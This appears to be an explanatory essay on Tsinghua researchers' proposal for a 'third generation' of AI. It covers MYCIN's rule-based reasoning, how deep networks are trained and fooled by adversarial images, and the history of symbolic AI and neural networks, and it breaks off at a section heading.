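# Symbolic AI, deep learning and the claim that a third generation of AI can be made secure by technical means

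## Symbolic AI, deep learning and the meaning of security

Third-generation AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that has not yet been built. Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed it with two colleagues. In *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) call AI that works from written knowledge the first generation and AI that learns from data the second. They argue that each captures only one side of human intelligence, and that a third generation should combine them and so become safe, trustworthy and explainable. Judging that claim requires understanding how the first two generations work and fail, and also that "safe" here translates a Chinese word with a wider meaning.

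### Reasoning from written rules

Symbolic AI, Zhang's first generation, is AI that reasons with explicit symbols and rules, mostly written by people. A symbol here is a token, such as STREPTOCOCCUS, that a program can store, compare and use in rules without any access to what the word means to a bacteriologist. A classic example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to advise physicians on which bacterium was probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. It was an early expert system, a type of program that later became popular and then fell out of favour. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a system into two main parts, a knowledge base of facts and rules about a subject and a general-purpose inference engine that chains the rules together. Because the two are separate, an expert can correct a medical rule without changing the inference engine.

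Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives one of MYCIN's rules in English, roughly as follows: if the organism stains gram-positive in a standard laboratory dye test, is a coccus (a round bacterium), and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that it is streptococcus. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, which ranges from −1 (disproof) through 0 (no net evidence) to +1 (certainty).

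Suppose the physician is certain of the stain, puts 0.9 on the round shape and puts 0.8 on the chains. MYCIN treats a list of conditions as no stronger than its weakest member, so the premise as a whole gets 0.8. The conclusion then gets the strength of the rule times the belief in its premise:

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Now let a second rule, working from different evidence, support streptococcus at 0.4. MYCIN does not simply add 0.4 to 0.56. The first rule has left a gap of 0.44 between the current belief and certainty, and the second rule closes four tenths of that gap:

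0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

Taking the rules in the other order gives the same total, as it should.

These figures look like probabilities but follow different rules. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the way the program combined certainty factors is inconsistent with their original definition. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from within the MYCIN project, acknowledges that the combined figure also approaches 1 quickly, even when each rule is weak. Five rules at 0.4 each already give 0.92, which is far too high if all five rest on the same piece of evidence.

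The project also found an outright fault in how MYCIN weighed evidence. Early versions totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the second figure from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the figure in favour to 0.999. One contrary rule at 0.8 then cut the net figure to 0.199, and since MYCIN discounted anything at or below 0.2, a single contrary rule could cancel any amount of support. This occasionally led to wrong conclusions. The builders replaced the subtraction with a formula that divides the difference by one minus the smaller of the two figures, which gave about 0.99 for the same case. The fault was in a single formula that people could read and change, and this is a large part of symbolic AI's appeal to anyone worried about dangerous machines.

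A physician could also request the program's reasons. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three findings it already has, and cites Rule 037, which requires only this one further fact. The physician then types HOW to query two of the three findings. MYCIN cites Rule 027, with its strength of 0.8, for one of them, and replies that the physician supplied the other, the stain result, in answer to question 11.

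MYCIN keeps a tree of the goals it has worked on, recording which rules it tried under each goal and which ones succeeded. WHY moves up the tree and HOW moves down it. Programmers built the rules from a library of 60 parts, each with an English template, so MYCIN recites a rule by filling in the blanks. For the streptococcus case above, it would recite the first rule and its three conditions, then the second rule, then the total of 0.736.

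Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system gave its answer. MYCIN did well by this measure up to a point, but it could not show a physician why growth in chains points to streptococcus. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* recounts that Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, himself noted that MYCIN held the rules but not the justifications for them. The numbers attached to the rules were also less clear than they seemed. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the rule for burned patients gives extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, partly because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A reader would take the figure for strength of evidence, but it also includes a judgement about how bad it would be to miss the infection, and MYCIN's explanation does not separate the two.

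### Fitting a function to data

Rules of this kind suit a subject that experts already discuss in words. They suit photographs badly. Spelling out a visual feature in terms of raw pixels is very laborious and often hopeless, as Sheth and Thirunarayan argued in *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI* (2021). Deep learning, Zhang's second generation, goes around the problem: it is AI that fits many-layered neural networks to data instead of following written rules. Zhang and colleagues put the whole idea in one line, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

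f* = argmin E[l(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph stored as a long list of numbers, and y is the right answer for it. f is a candidate function that turns inputs into answers, taken from a family that the engineer fixes in advance. The loss l is a penalty that grows as f(x) gets further from y. E is the average over the data, and argmin means the member of the family that makes that average smallest, which is called f*.

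The family of functions f(x) = w × x, with a single weight w, is small enough to search by hand. Suppose three examples pair the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the answers 2, 4 and 7, and the penalty is the square of the error. With w = 2, the errors are 0, 0 and 1, and the average penalty is 0.33. With w = 2.2, the errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the average penalty falls to 0.12. The best value, about 2.21, comes from the examples rather than from an expert.

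A deep network does the same with far more weights (in 2020 Zhang and colleagues were already writing about models with a billion or even a hundred billion). Its units sit in layers, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the result on. Training is the search for good weights. The computer runs examples through the network and uses backpropagation to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average penalty. It then uses gradient descent to move all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process many times.

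The engineer wants low error on photographs that were not in the training set. Low error in training does not guarantee this, which is called generalisation. A network may be too simple to follow the pattern (underfitting) or so complex that it memorises the accidents of its sample (overfitting). Zhang and colleagues list three conditions under which f* would converge on the true function: the engineer chooses the network and the penalty independently of the data, the number of examples is enormous, and the examples are complete and free of noise. Real data never meet the last condition, and Zhang and colleagues trace some of deep learning's fragility to that.

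Sheth and Thirunarayan illustrate the worry with a network that separates pictures of wolves from pictures of dogs. They ask how anyone would know that it has not merely learned to separate snow from no snow. If every wolf in the training set stands in snow, the network can achieve a low average penalty by detecting snow, but it would then classify a husky in snow as a wolf.

Looking inside the network for a snow rule is not much use. MYCIN's 0.7 is part of a rule with three conditions and a conclusion, whereas a network's weight belongs to a connection between two unnamed units, and its effect on the answer depends on the other weights. The same weight is used to classify dogs, mountains and everything else, so changing it shifts many answers slightly. There is also no proposition attached to it that a person could check against a textbook or strike out. According to Sheth and Thirunarayan,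 training gives people no explicit description of what the network has learned.

Whole units are sometimes easier to interpret than single weights, but the labels people give them can mislead. Zhang and colleagues describe a unit that seemed to detect birds, number 147 in a late layer of the image network VGG-16. It responded most strongly to a local patch on a bird's head. Doctored pictures of people, beer bottles and horses contained similar patches, which activated the unit, and the network classified the pictures as birds. The label "bird" would therefore have been accurate for unit 147 only on ordinary pictures.

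Researchers have tools for explaining a trained network after the fact, for example by drawing pictures of what its units respond to or by isolating the parts that matter most for a given decision. The Tsinghua group built some of these tools, but Zhang and colleagues leave it open whether such explanations match the network's inner workings. That doubt hardly arises with MYCIN, because its printout shows the rules the program ran.

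### An attack worked by hand

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs are unusual, noisy or chosen by an attacker. The wolf in the snow is a failure on an unusual input. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The arithmetic that explains why a slight alteration can be enough is easiest to follow in a classifier much simpler than a deep network.

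Suppose the classifier has 100 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. A score above zero means "mountain" and a score below zero means "dog". One picture of a mountain scores +0.3, so the classifier labels it correctly.

An attacker who knows the weights now changes each input by 0.05, a twentieth of the full range. (Assume no input lies so close to 0 or 1 that it lacks the room.) Where the weight is +0.1 the attacker lowers the input, and where the weight is −0.1 the attacker raises it. Either way the score drops by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is next to nothing. But all 100 inputs push in the same direction:

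100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

The score is now negative, so the answer is "dog". Changing each input by anything over 0.03 would have been enough, and that threshold is one exact measure of the classifier's robustness on this picture.

If each input instead moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the movements cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.05, a tenth of what the attacker achieves. To change the answer, the noise would have to shift the score by six times that amount. A classifier can therefore be very robust to noise and not at all robust to an attacker on the same picture, and testing it with noisy pictures would not reveal the weakness. With weights of the same size, the attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with its square root. A colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 inputs.

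An attacker with access to a deep network can compute which way to change each pixel of a given photograph to do the most harm, make a small change, and repeat the process. Zhang and colleagues report that their own group did this to an image network called Inception v3, which had correctly classified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After ten rounds, the group had a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice. With the noise added, the network classified the photograph as a dog with 99.99% confidence. This single example doesn't establish how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that a high confidence figure is no protection, since the figure was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one.

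The training formula partly explains this. Training reduces the average error, and a photograph of the Alps with precisely that noise on it would almost never turn up by chance, so it contributes almost nothing to the average. Attackers, however, deliberately search for the worst case.

Symbolic AI can also be attacked. MYCIN had no image input whose pixels could be subtly altered, so an attacker would have had to type in something false, which a colleague could notice. But the program accepted the physician's report of the stain without verifying it. A false answer to question 11 would have led through the rules to a false conclusion, accompanied by an orderly explanation. Readable rules make checking easier, but they don't remove the need for someone to do it.

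### Four hazards and one Chinese word

People who ask for secure AI may have different dangers in mind. One is error, where the system fails without anyone trying to make it fail, as with the husky in the snow or MYCIN's faulty subtraction. Another is attack on the system, as with the photograph of the Alps. A third is misuse, where the system does what its user asks but the user means harm, as when someone gets a chatbot to help design a weapon. A fourth is loss of human control, where the system acts in ways its operators did not choose and cannot correct or stop.

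These hazards overlap somewhat. Someone who tricks a chatbot out of its refusals, for example, is attacking the system in order to misuse it. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one hazard may do nothing for another. Better robustness, if it can be achieved, helps against honest error and attack. It does not obviously help against misuse and could make it worse, since a more dependable model is also more useful to a poisoner. Explainability helps people find errors and might warn operators early that a system is starting to act in ways they did not intend, although knowing why a machine is doing something does not necessarily enable them to stop it. Even a good explanation of a model's inner workings does not reveal what the user plans to do with the answer.

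In English, safety roughly means freedom from harmful failure, and security means resistance to attackers. Unintended error and loss of control usually count as safety problems and attacks as security problems, while misuse can count as either. Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), that covers both safety and security.

The English abstract of the Tsinghua article promises AI technology that is "safe, trustworthy, reliable, and extensible". *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023), the English version, keeps "safe". The first item in the Chinese list is *anquan*, and the body of the Chinese article uses the same word in a question about why deep learning is so fragile, so easy to attack and deceive, and so lacking in *anquan*. An English writer would probably have used "insecure" there. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily take the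 promise to mean freedom from harm in general, but the passage on deep learning's flaws is mostly about doctored pictures.

Official texts raise the same difficulty. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has "safety" in its English title and "security" in its first principle, presumably for one Chinese word. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "security" throughout its heading and opening. Yet the opening goes straight to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the sort of worry that English speakers call AI safety, whereas the title alone would lead a reader to expect a paper about hackers.

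Chinese policy groups all these things together, so the breadth is more than a translation problem. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the second version of the framework lists risks including hallucinated outputs (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes, the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, and AI self-awareness. These cover honest error, misuse and something close to loss of control. The framework's technical remedies include adversarial training, a defence against attack. It also lists energy consumption and carbon emissions, which fit none of the four hazards.

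Some of the difference goes beyond vocabulary. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to what the Chinese state wants from AI, and that important parts of the state's idea of safety and security are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. If that is right, two governments could sign the same statement about safe AI, agree on its translation, and still want different things from a chatbot. But it would be unfair to read all of this into a technical article. To explain why deep learning lacks *anquan*, Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a mountain classified as a dog and a beer bottle classified as a bird. Neither example involves a malicious user or a system that its operators can no longer stop.

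## How symbolic AI gave way to deep learning, and whether these were generations

Zhang and colleagues write that symbolic AI and connectionism (the older name for the neural-network approach) started at the same time, and that they number the two only for convenience. But numbered generations suggest that one replaces another, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Anyone who accepts a first and a second generation will also tend to expect a third, so it matters how well the numbers fit what happened.

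### Both approaches in one proposal

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a two-month study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College for the following summer. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they speculated that a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, which is the idea behind symbolic AI. The next topic they listed was "neuron nets", and how a set of hypothetical neurons might form concepts. They reported partial results and called for more theory. The same people were interested in both ideas. Minsky, later the best-known critic of neural networks, had already written a doctoral thesis on them and built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets.

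Newell and Simon made a much stronger claim for symbolic AI in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award. They proposed that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that holds symbols, combines them into expressions and turns these into new expressions by rules that depend only on their form. "Sufficient" means that a computer with the right symbols and rules could be intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything intelligent, including the human brain, must be a symbol system at some level. If this physical symbol system hypothesis is true, a neural network could become intelligent only by manipulating symbols.

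Early symbolic programs mostly worked by search, trying out sequences of actions until one reached the goal. The number of possible sequences grows rapidly with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans. Researchers coped by restricting their programs to small, simplified worlds. The most famous result was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for a 1971 thesis. It answered typed English questions about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, even intricate ones such as whether any object was bigger than all the pyramids but narrower than whatever it stood on. Fragility was nevertheless a problem for AI well before deep learning. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, recounts that Winograd later said SHRDLU's celebrated dialogue followed a careful script and the program was never robust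 enough to work reliably, even in its world of blocks.

### The perceptron and the case against it

Frank Rosenblatt took up the other item on the Dartmouth list. In 1958 Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple neural network whose output unit follows this rule:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > b, and otherwise y = 0

The x's are inputs, the w's are weights and b is a threshold. The learning procedure raises the weights on the active inputs when the unit wrongly gives 0 and lowers them when it wrongly gives 1. Rosenblatt first simulated the idea on a computer, which learned from examples to tell left from right, and then built a machine to carry it out. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) describes this machine, the Mark I Perceptron of 1960, which the US Navy's research office paid for. It had a grid of 400 photocells for a retina and 512 "association units", and it learned by using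 electric motors to turn dials that changed the weights.

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what perceptrons could not do. The best-known limitation is that a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A perceptron outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold b, and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so b cannot be negative. When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ > b and w₂ > b. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2b, and 2b is at least b because b is not negative. But when both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ b. No weights and threshold satisfy all these conditions, so training cannot find them.

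Adding a layer solves this problem. One hidden unit fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5 (at least one input is on), and another fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5 (both are on). An output unit that subtracts the second from the first, with a threshold of 0.5, computes exclusive-or. But a person chose these weights. In 1969 nobody had a good general way for a machine to learn the weights of hidden units, and Minsky and Papert judged that extending perceptrons would be "sterile". Zhang and colleagues call the criticism fatal and say that it put connectionism into a slump of more than ten years.

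Sociologists have closely examined that word "fatal". Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) treats the episode as a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. On this view, the winning side's technical superiority cannot explain the outcome, because the two sides were arguing about which approach was superior. Once a side has won, it gains students, posts and textbooks, and its position comes to look self-evidently right. In a later article, Olazaran argued that the official reading of Minsky and Papert's proofs, that people should give up on neural networks, owed much to symbolic AI researchers' need to establish their field and justify their claim on resources.

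The proof that networks with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute exclusive-or is valid regardless of who funds the research, so social factors cannot fully explain why researchers abandoned neural networks. But abandoning them also depended on a guess that nobody would learn to train networks with more layers, which turned out to be wrong. Prestige and money could have influenced researchers' willingness to accept that guess.

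Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) write in *Neurons spike back* that the symbolic movement long "mocked and ostracized" the connectionists. Haigh's survey of textbooks supports this. Patrick Winston's textbook, the most widely adopted of the early ones, never mentioned connectionism, even though Winston specialised in machine learning and vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed it in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to start from a random network had succeeded.

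Papert rejected the role of villain. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the site Daily Papert, he made fun of the standard history as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics (the postwar study of control and feedback in animals and machines), one natural and one artificial. The tale is as favorable to the connectionists as the textbooks had been to their rivals, and a history divided into two generations is somewhat neat in the same way.

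### What it cost to keep the rules up to date

While neural networks were out of favour, symbolic AI changed direction. General search methods had done poorly outside toy worlds, and Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford argued that what mattered was knowledge of a particular subject. DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum developed with the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg and others between 1965 and 1975, inferred the structure of organic molecules from their chemical formulae and mass spectra. MYCIN followed in the 1970s. By then specialists called knowledge engineers were interviewing experts, turning their answers into rules, running test cases and returning to the expert whenever a chain of rules ended in a mistake.

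The business world learned about the method mainly from XCON, also known as R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and customers often ordered parts that would not work together or left out ones they needed. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program checked each order, added or replaced parts where necessary, and drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components should go. DEC's factories had used it regularly since January 1980. By 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC about $25 million a year. Haigh reports that DEC boasted of saving over $40 million with XCON and a related system together.

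R1 was hard to maintain. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, writes that the version that arrived from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 had about 750 rules (Haigh gives 480 for the initial release). Most of the DEC engineers who were to maintain it knew little about AI, and none knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could manage alone. By then it had 1,000 rules, and by 1984 it had 2,500. DEC set up a training programme for such work, a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

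After seven years XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. DEC designed a new rule language, hoping to make the changes easier. By 1989, Haigh reports, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

DEC could afford this. Even at $200,000 each, a generous guess for the time, 59 people would have cost about $12 million a year, well below either estimate of the savings. Most other companies had neither DEC's volume of orders nor its supply of engineers. They had bought software to do without scarce experts, then had to hire a new kind of expert who was even scarcer. A computer manufacturer also revises its catalogue far more often than bacteriologists revise their description of streptococcus. Readable rules can be a safety advantage, as with MYCIN's faulty subtraction, but only if someone keeps paying people to read them.

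Douglas Lenat tried to encode common sense in a program, as XCON had encoded knowledge about computer parts. His Cyc project, begun in the 1980s, aimed to give a reasoning program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that the initial work would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Haigh writes that the grand vision never materialised, partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible to develop.

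### One winter or two

The usual history of symbolic AI includes two crashes, or "AI winters", one in the 1970s and one starting in the late 1980s. Zhang and colleagues also place a low point in the early 1970s, and say that expert systems then revived the field.

Haigh found no sign of the earlier winter in membership records. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, another column in Communications of the ACM, reports that the AI interest group of the ACM, the main American society for computing, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, the supposed depth of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% over the nine years to 1978. Membership measures interest rather than money or results, and Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories living on American military funding may well have suffered. Their researchers and graduates were also the most likely to write memoirs.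 *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues more broadly that AI insiders have written most of the histories, usually from a narrowly American point of view.

Haigh has no doubt that the later crash happened. The market for expert systems collapsed, and at the end of 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave up its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle. Even this winter may have been partly local, since AI funding and publications in South Korea were rising steadily at about the same time.

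Wages, training and inflated promises had a good deal to do with the decline of symbolic AI. Neural networks did not replace XCON in DEC's factories. Deep learning was not yet ready to replace expert systems when they declined, and for about twenty years neither approach dominated the field.

### Backpropagation, chess, pictures and Go

Most of what deep learning needed already existed. According to Zhang and colleagues, Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed gradient descent in 1847, and Seppo Linnainmaa set out backpropagation in his master's thesis in 1970, a year after *Perceptrons*. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a vision network that was the forerunner of later image classifiers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and a colleague showed how backpropagation could train networks with hidden units.

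Backpropagation let a machine find the kind of weights that a person had to choose by hand for the exclusive-or network. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. If a smooth slope replaces the jump, every small change has a small effect, which backpropagation can trace back through the hidden layer.

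Deep learning needed faster computers and more data. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems also let connectionists run networks with many layers. Since "AI" had come to mean symbolic AI, much of this work went on under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

Symbolic AI had its greatest public triumph in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second and used alpha-beta pruning to avoid examining many more. Suppose it has found a move that leaves it slightly ahead at worst, and then finds that the opponent could answer a second move by winning a knight. It can reject the second move without examining any other replies, because the opponent needs only one good reply. Deep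 Blue scored the positions it reached with an evaluation function that had 6,000 adjustable numbers, which its builders tuned in practice games against masters. It also drew on 700,000 games that masters had played.

Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition. Zhang and colleagues report that the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures in about 20,000 categories, fell from 50% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, when a Microsoft network beat the human error rate of 5.1%. The 50% figure somewhat exaggerates the fall. The 3.57% comes from a contest with 1,000 categories, in which a network got five guesses per picture, and on that measure the best entry of 2011 was wrong about 26% of the time. A drop from 26% to under 4% in four years was still a remarkable improvement, and it did not depend on hand-written rules for recognising objects.

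In March 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Before 2015, no program had played Go better than a good amateur. Zhang and colleagues call AlphaGo's victory the peak of the second generation. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and to estimate who was likely to win from a given position. A tree search then played out sequences of moves, concentrating on those the networks rated highly, and used the results to revise the networks' initial estimates.

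### How badly the numbers fit

AlphaGo is hard to place in this scheme of generations. Searching ahead through a tree of explicit moves is among the most central techniques of symbolic AI, and it is mostly what Deep Blue did. Zhang and colleagues list AlphaGo's tree search among the algorithms behind the second generation's success and say that it needed no expert knowledge, only the layout of the board. But the search also needed the rules of Go, which people supplied, and the version that beat Lee had learned from records of human games. Deep Blue, a symbolic system, also relied on thousands of numbers that its builders tuned by trial.

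The dates also fit the generations poorly. In the Tsinghua account, symbolic AI dominated until the 1980s and connectionism grew from the 1990s, yet the main showpiece of the first generation is a chess match in 1997. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, using over a hundred methods of reasoning on text equal to 200 million printed pages. Zhang and colleagues reasonably discuss Watson as a lesson for the third generation, but this means that a precedent for a supposedly future kind of AI is older than AlphaGo.

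They also write that the early expert systems, including XCON, were small and hard to put to practical use, and that symbolic AI only mastered large and complex systems with Deep Blue. But by the time XCON reached 6,200 rules, it had been configuring DEC's orders every working day for years, which is hard to reconcile with their account. Leaving out XCON's success makes it easier to present symbolic AI as a generation that reached its limits, but it also leaves out the most useful evidence about how symbolic AI fails even when a system succeeds in practical use.

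Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, instead counts deep learning as the third of three waves. The first wave includes symbolic AI and connectionism, and the second includes statistical models, neural networks and expert systems. Xu agrees with the Tsinghua group that AI should now combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power, but they disagree about whether this would be a new generation or an improvement to the present one. DARPA also counts three waves, but divides them differently from both.

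Song and Chen (2025) report in *WAIC2025* that two speakers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 gave two further accounts. Hinton described a contest between two paradigms, one based on logic and one on biology, with no third to come. Zheng Nanning, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described four stages: expert systems, machine learning from features chosen by hand, deep learning, and a future "intention-driven" AI that would understand the world as people do. Zheng put present-day AI in the third stage. According to Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Andy Clark's 1996 textbook gave three main approaches, the third being artificial life, in which programs evolve. Hardly anyone would now count artificial life as a separate generation.

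Deep learning is thus the second of two generations, the second of three, the third of three or the third of four, depending on who is counting. The people counting largely agree about what happened in 1986 and 2016 but differ over what they want to come next.

### What a generation label does

Japan had already used a generation number to name a national programme, the Fifth Generation Computer project, which its Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched in 1982. The earlier generations were of hardware (vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with very many components). The fifth was to be machines designed for logical inference, which would run many processors in parallel and which people could address in ordinary language. Over about ten years the government spent more than ¥50 billion, roughly $400 million. The researchers built working parallel machines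 and software based on logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements and running it derives what follows from them. But the machines were not widely used commercially. Ordinary computers were becoming so cheap and fast that special hardware for inference was hard to justify.

Most accounts call Japan's Fifth Generation project a commercial failure. Haigh is more interested in its effects abroad, where the "fifth generation" label was very successful. Feigenbaum, who by then had a stake in expert-system companies, led what Haigh calls a hugely successful campaign to present the Japanese project as a grave economic threat to the United States. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, Britain launched the Alvey programme and Europe the ESPRIT programme. An American industrial consortium set up to counter Japan paid for Cyc. The label made a country with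 only fourth-generation computers seem behind before anyone knew whether the Japanese machines would work. The slump that followed also hurt people who had promised nothing. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator observes that AI's busts cut research funding as well as commercial investment.

Numbering the generations of AI also changes how people think about faults. Calling adversarial examples a second-generation problem suggests that the next generation will fix them. But they may be a property of fitting functions to data, in which case there is no reason to expect them to disappear. The label makes the first view easier to assume without providing evidence for it. Haigh's column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, also in Communications of the ACM, makes a similar complaint about the field's name, arguing that calling language models "artificial intelligence" primes customers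 to believe in abilities that the models lack.

Zhang and colleagues have a good reply to these objections. They were reviewing AI's technical problems and said that the names were for convenience, and a simplified scheme can still identify real faults. Doctors sort diabetes into types without supposing that one type succeeded the other. Read this way, the division is useful because it separates systems by where their knowledge comes from, which predicts a good deal about how they go wrong. When people write the knowledge down, someone has to keep it current, and the system cannot handle cases for which nobody thought to write a rule, as XCON's maintainers knew. When a system gets its knowledge from data, nobody has to write the rules, but nobody can read them either, and a faint pattern of noise can make the system label a picture of the Alps as a dog. These faults are real even if a historian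 is right to object to the chronology.

The diagnosis holds if "generation" means "type". The forecast is harder to defend, because types do not succeed one another on a schedule, and a hybrid may inherit the weaknesses of its parts as well as their strengths. A badly designed hybrid could need 59 maintainers, as XCON did, and still be fooled by noise added to a picture of a mountain. Whether a better one would be secure is a question of engineering rather than of generations, and depends on how exactly the written knowledge constrains the network.

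## The Tsinghua case for a secure third generation

Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang devote most of their article to how knowledge might constrain a network. They trace deep learning's fragility to what a network fails to learn from data, then describe two designs that might supply what is missing and a third that combines them. They also admit doubts that are missing from the publicity for a later product based on their ideas.

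### From incomplete data to a fooled network

Zhang and colleagues argue that a large enough network can approximate any function, so training on plentiful, complete and noise-free data should converge on the true function. They think practical results support this. For instance, the accuracy of speech recognition with little background noise was stuck at about 80% until 2001 but had passed 95% by 2017.

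Real measurements are always noisy and incomplete, so the guarantee does not hold. Many different networks may then fit the training examples well but disagree on other inputs, and this problem gets worse as models grow while data stay limited. Engineers can limit an over-complex network through regularisation, usually by adding a penalty for complexity to the training formula. Zhang and colleagues accept that this helps up to a point, but still expect poor data to harm performance on new cases.

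Zhang and colleagues then argue that the network learns local patches that recur across pictures, and hardly ever learns parts that mean something, such as a dog's legs, head and tail. Their evidence is the unit in VGG-16 that responded to a patch on a bird's head and then to similar patches on a beer bottle. Legs, a head and a tail in the right arrangement make a dog, and a person who is challenged can point to them. Patches don't combine like this. When a network relies on them, its label can't be explained in terms a person would recognise, and anyone who can reproduce the patch can obtain the label. They conclude that deep learning has reached sensation but not perception.

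In this account, opacity and fragility therefore have the same cause, which is a large part of its appeal. If the account is right, a machine that learned meaningful parts would be easier to explain and harder to fool.

However, the two halves of the diagnosis support different remedies. If the trouble is incomplete and noisy data, the obvious response is to collect more and cleaner data, which is still a second-generation approach. Only the claim about patches gives a reason to add knowledge. Better data might not have helped with the photograph of the Alps, because noise like that almost never occurs by chance.

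The Tsinghua group describes the attack on that photograph in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). A plain iterative attack recalculates the most harmful direction for each pixel in every round and takes a small step that way. The momentum attack adds each round's direction to a running total and steps in the direction of that total. Suppose the calculated direction for a pixel is brighter in the first two rounds, at strength 1 each, and darker in the third, at strength 0.5. In the third round, the plain attack darkens the pixel, while the momentum attack keeps brightening it because the total is still 1.5 towards brighter.

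The running total matters most when attackers don't have the target network's weights. They can compute the noise on a network of their own and hope it also fools the target. Plain iteration tends to exploit quirks of the attackers' own network, and the running total smooths some of these out. With ten rounds, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* reports success rates near 100% against networks whose weights the attacker knows. Against other networks, the success rate was in most cases more than double that of plain iteration.

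One result from the same experiments fits the diagnosis poorly. The transferred attacks succeeded less than 16% of the time against a network trained on adversarial examples, even though that network had no added knowledge of dogs or mountains. Ordinary deep learning can therefore become harder to fool without learning concepts such as legs. The result covers only attackers without access to the weights, so it falls far short of showing a cure.

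### Giving symbols something to mean

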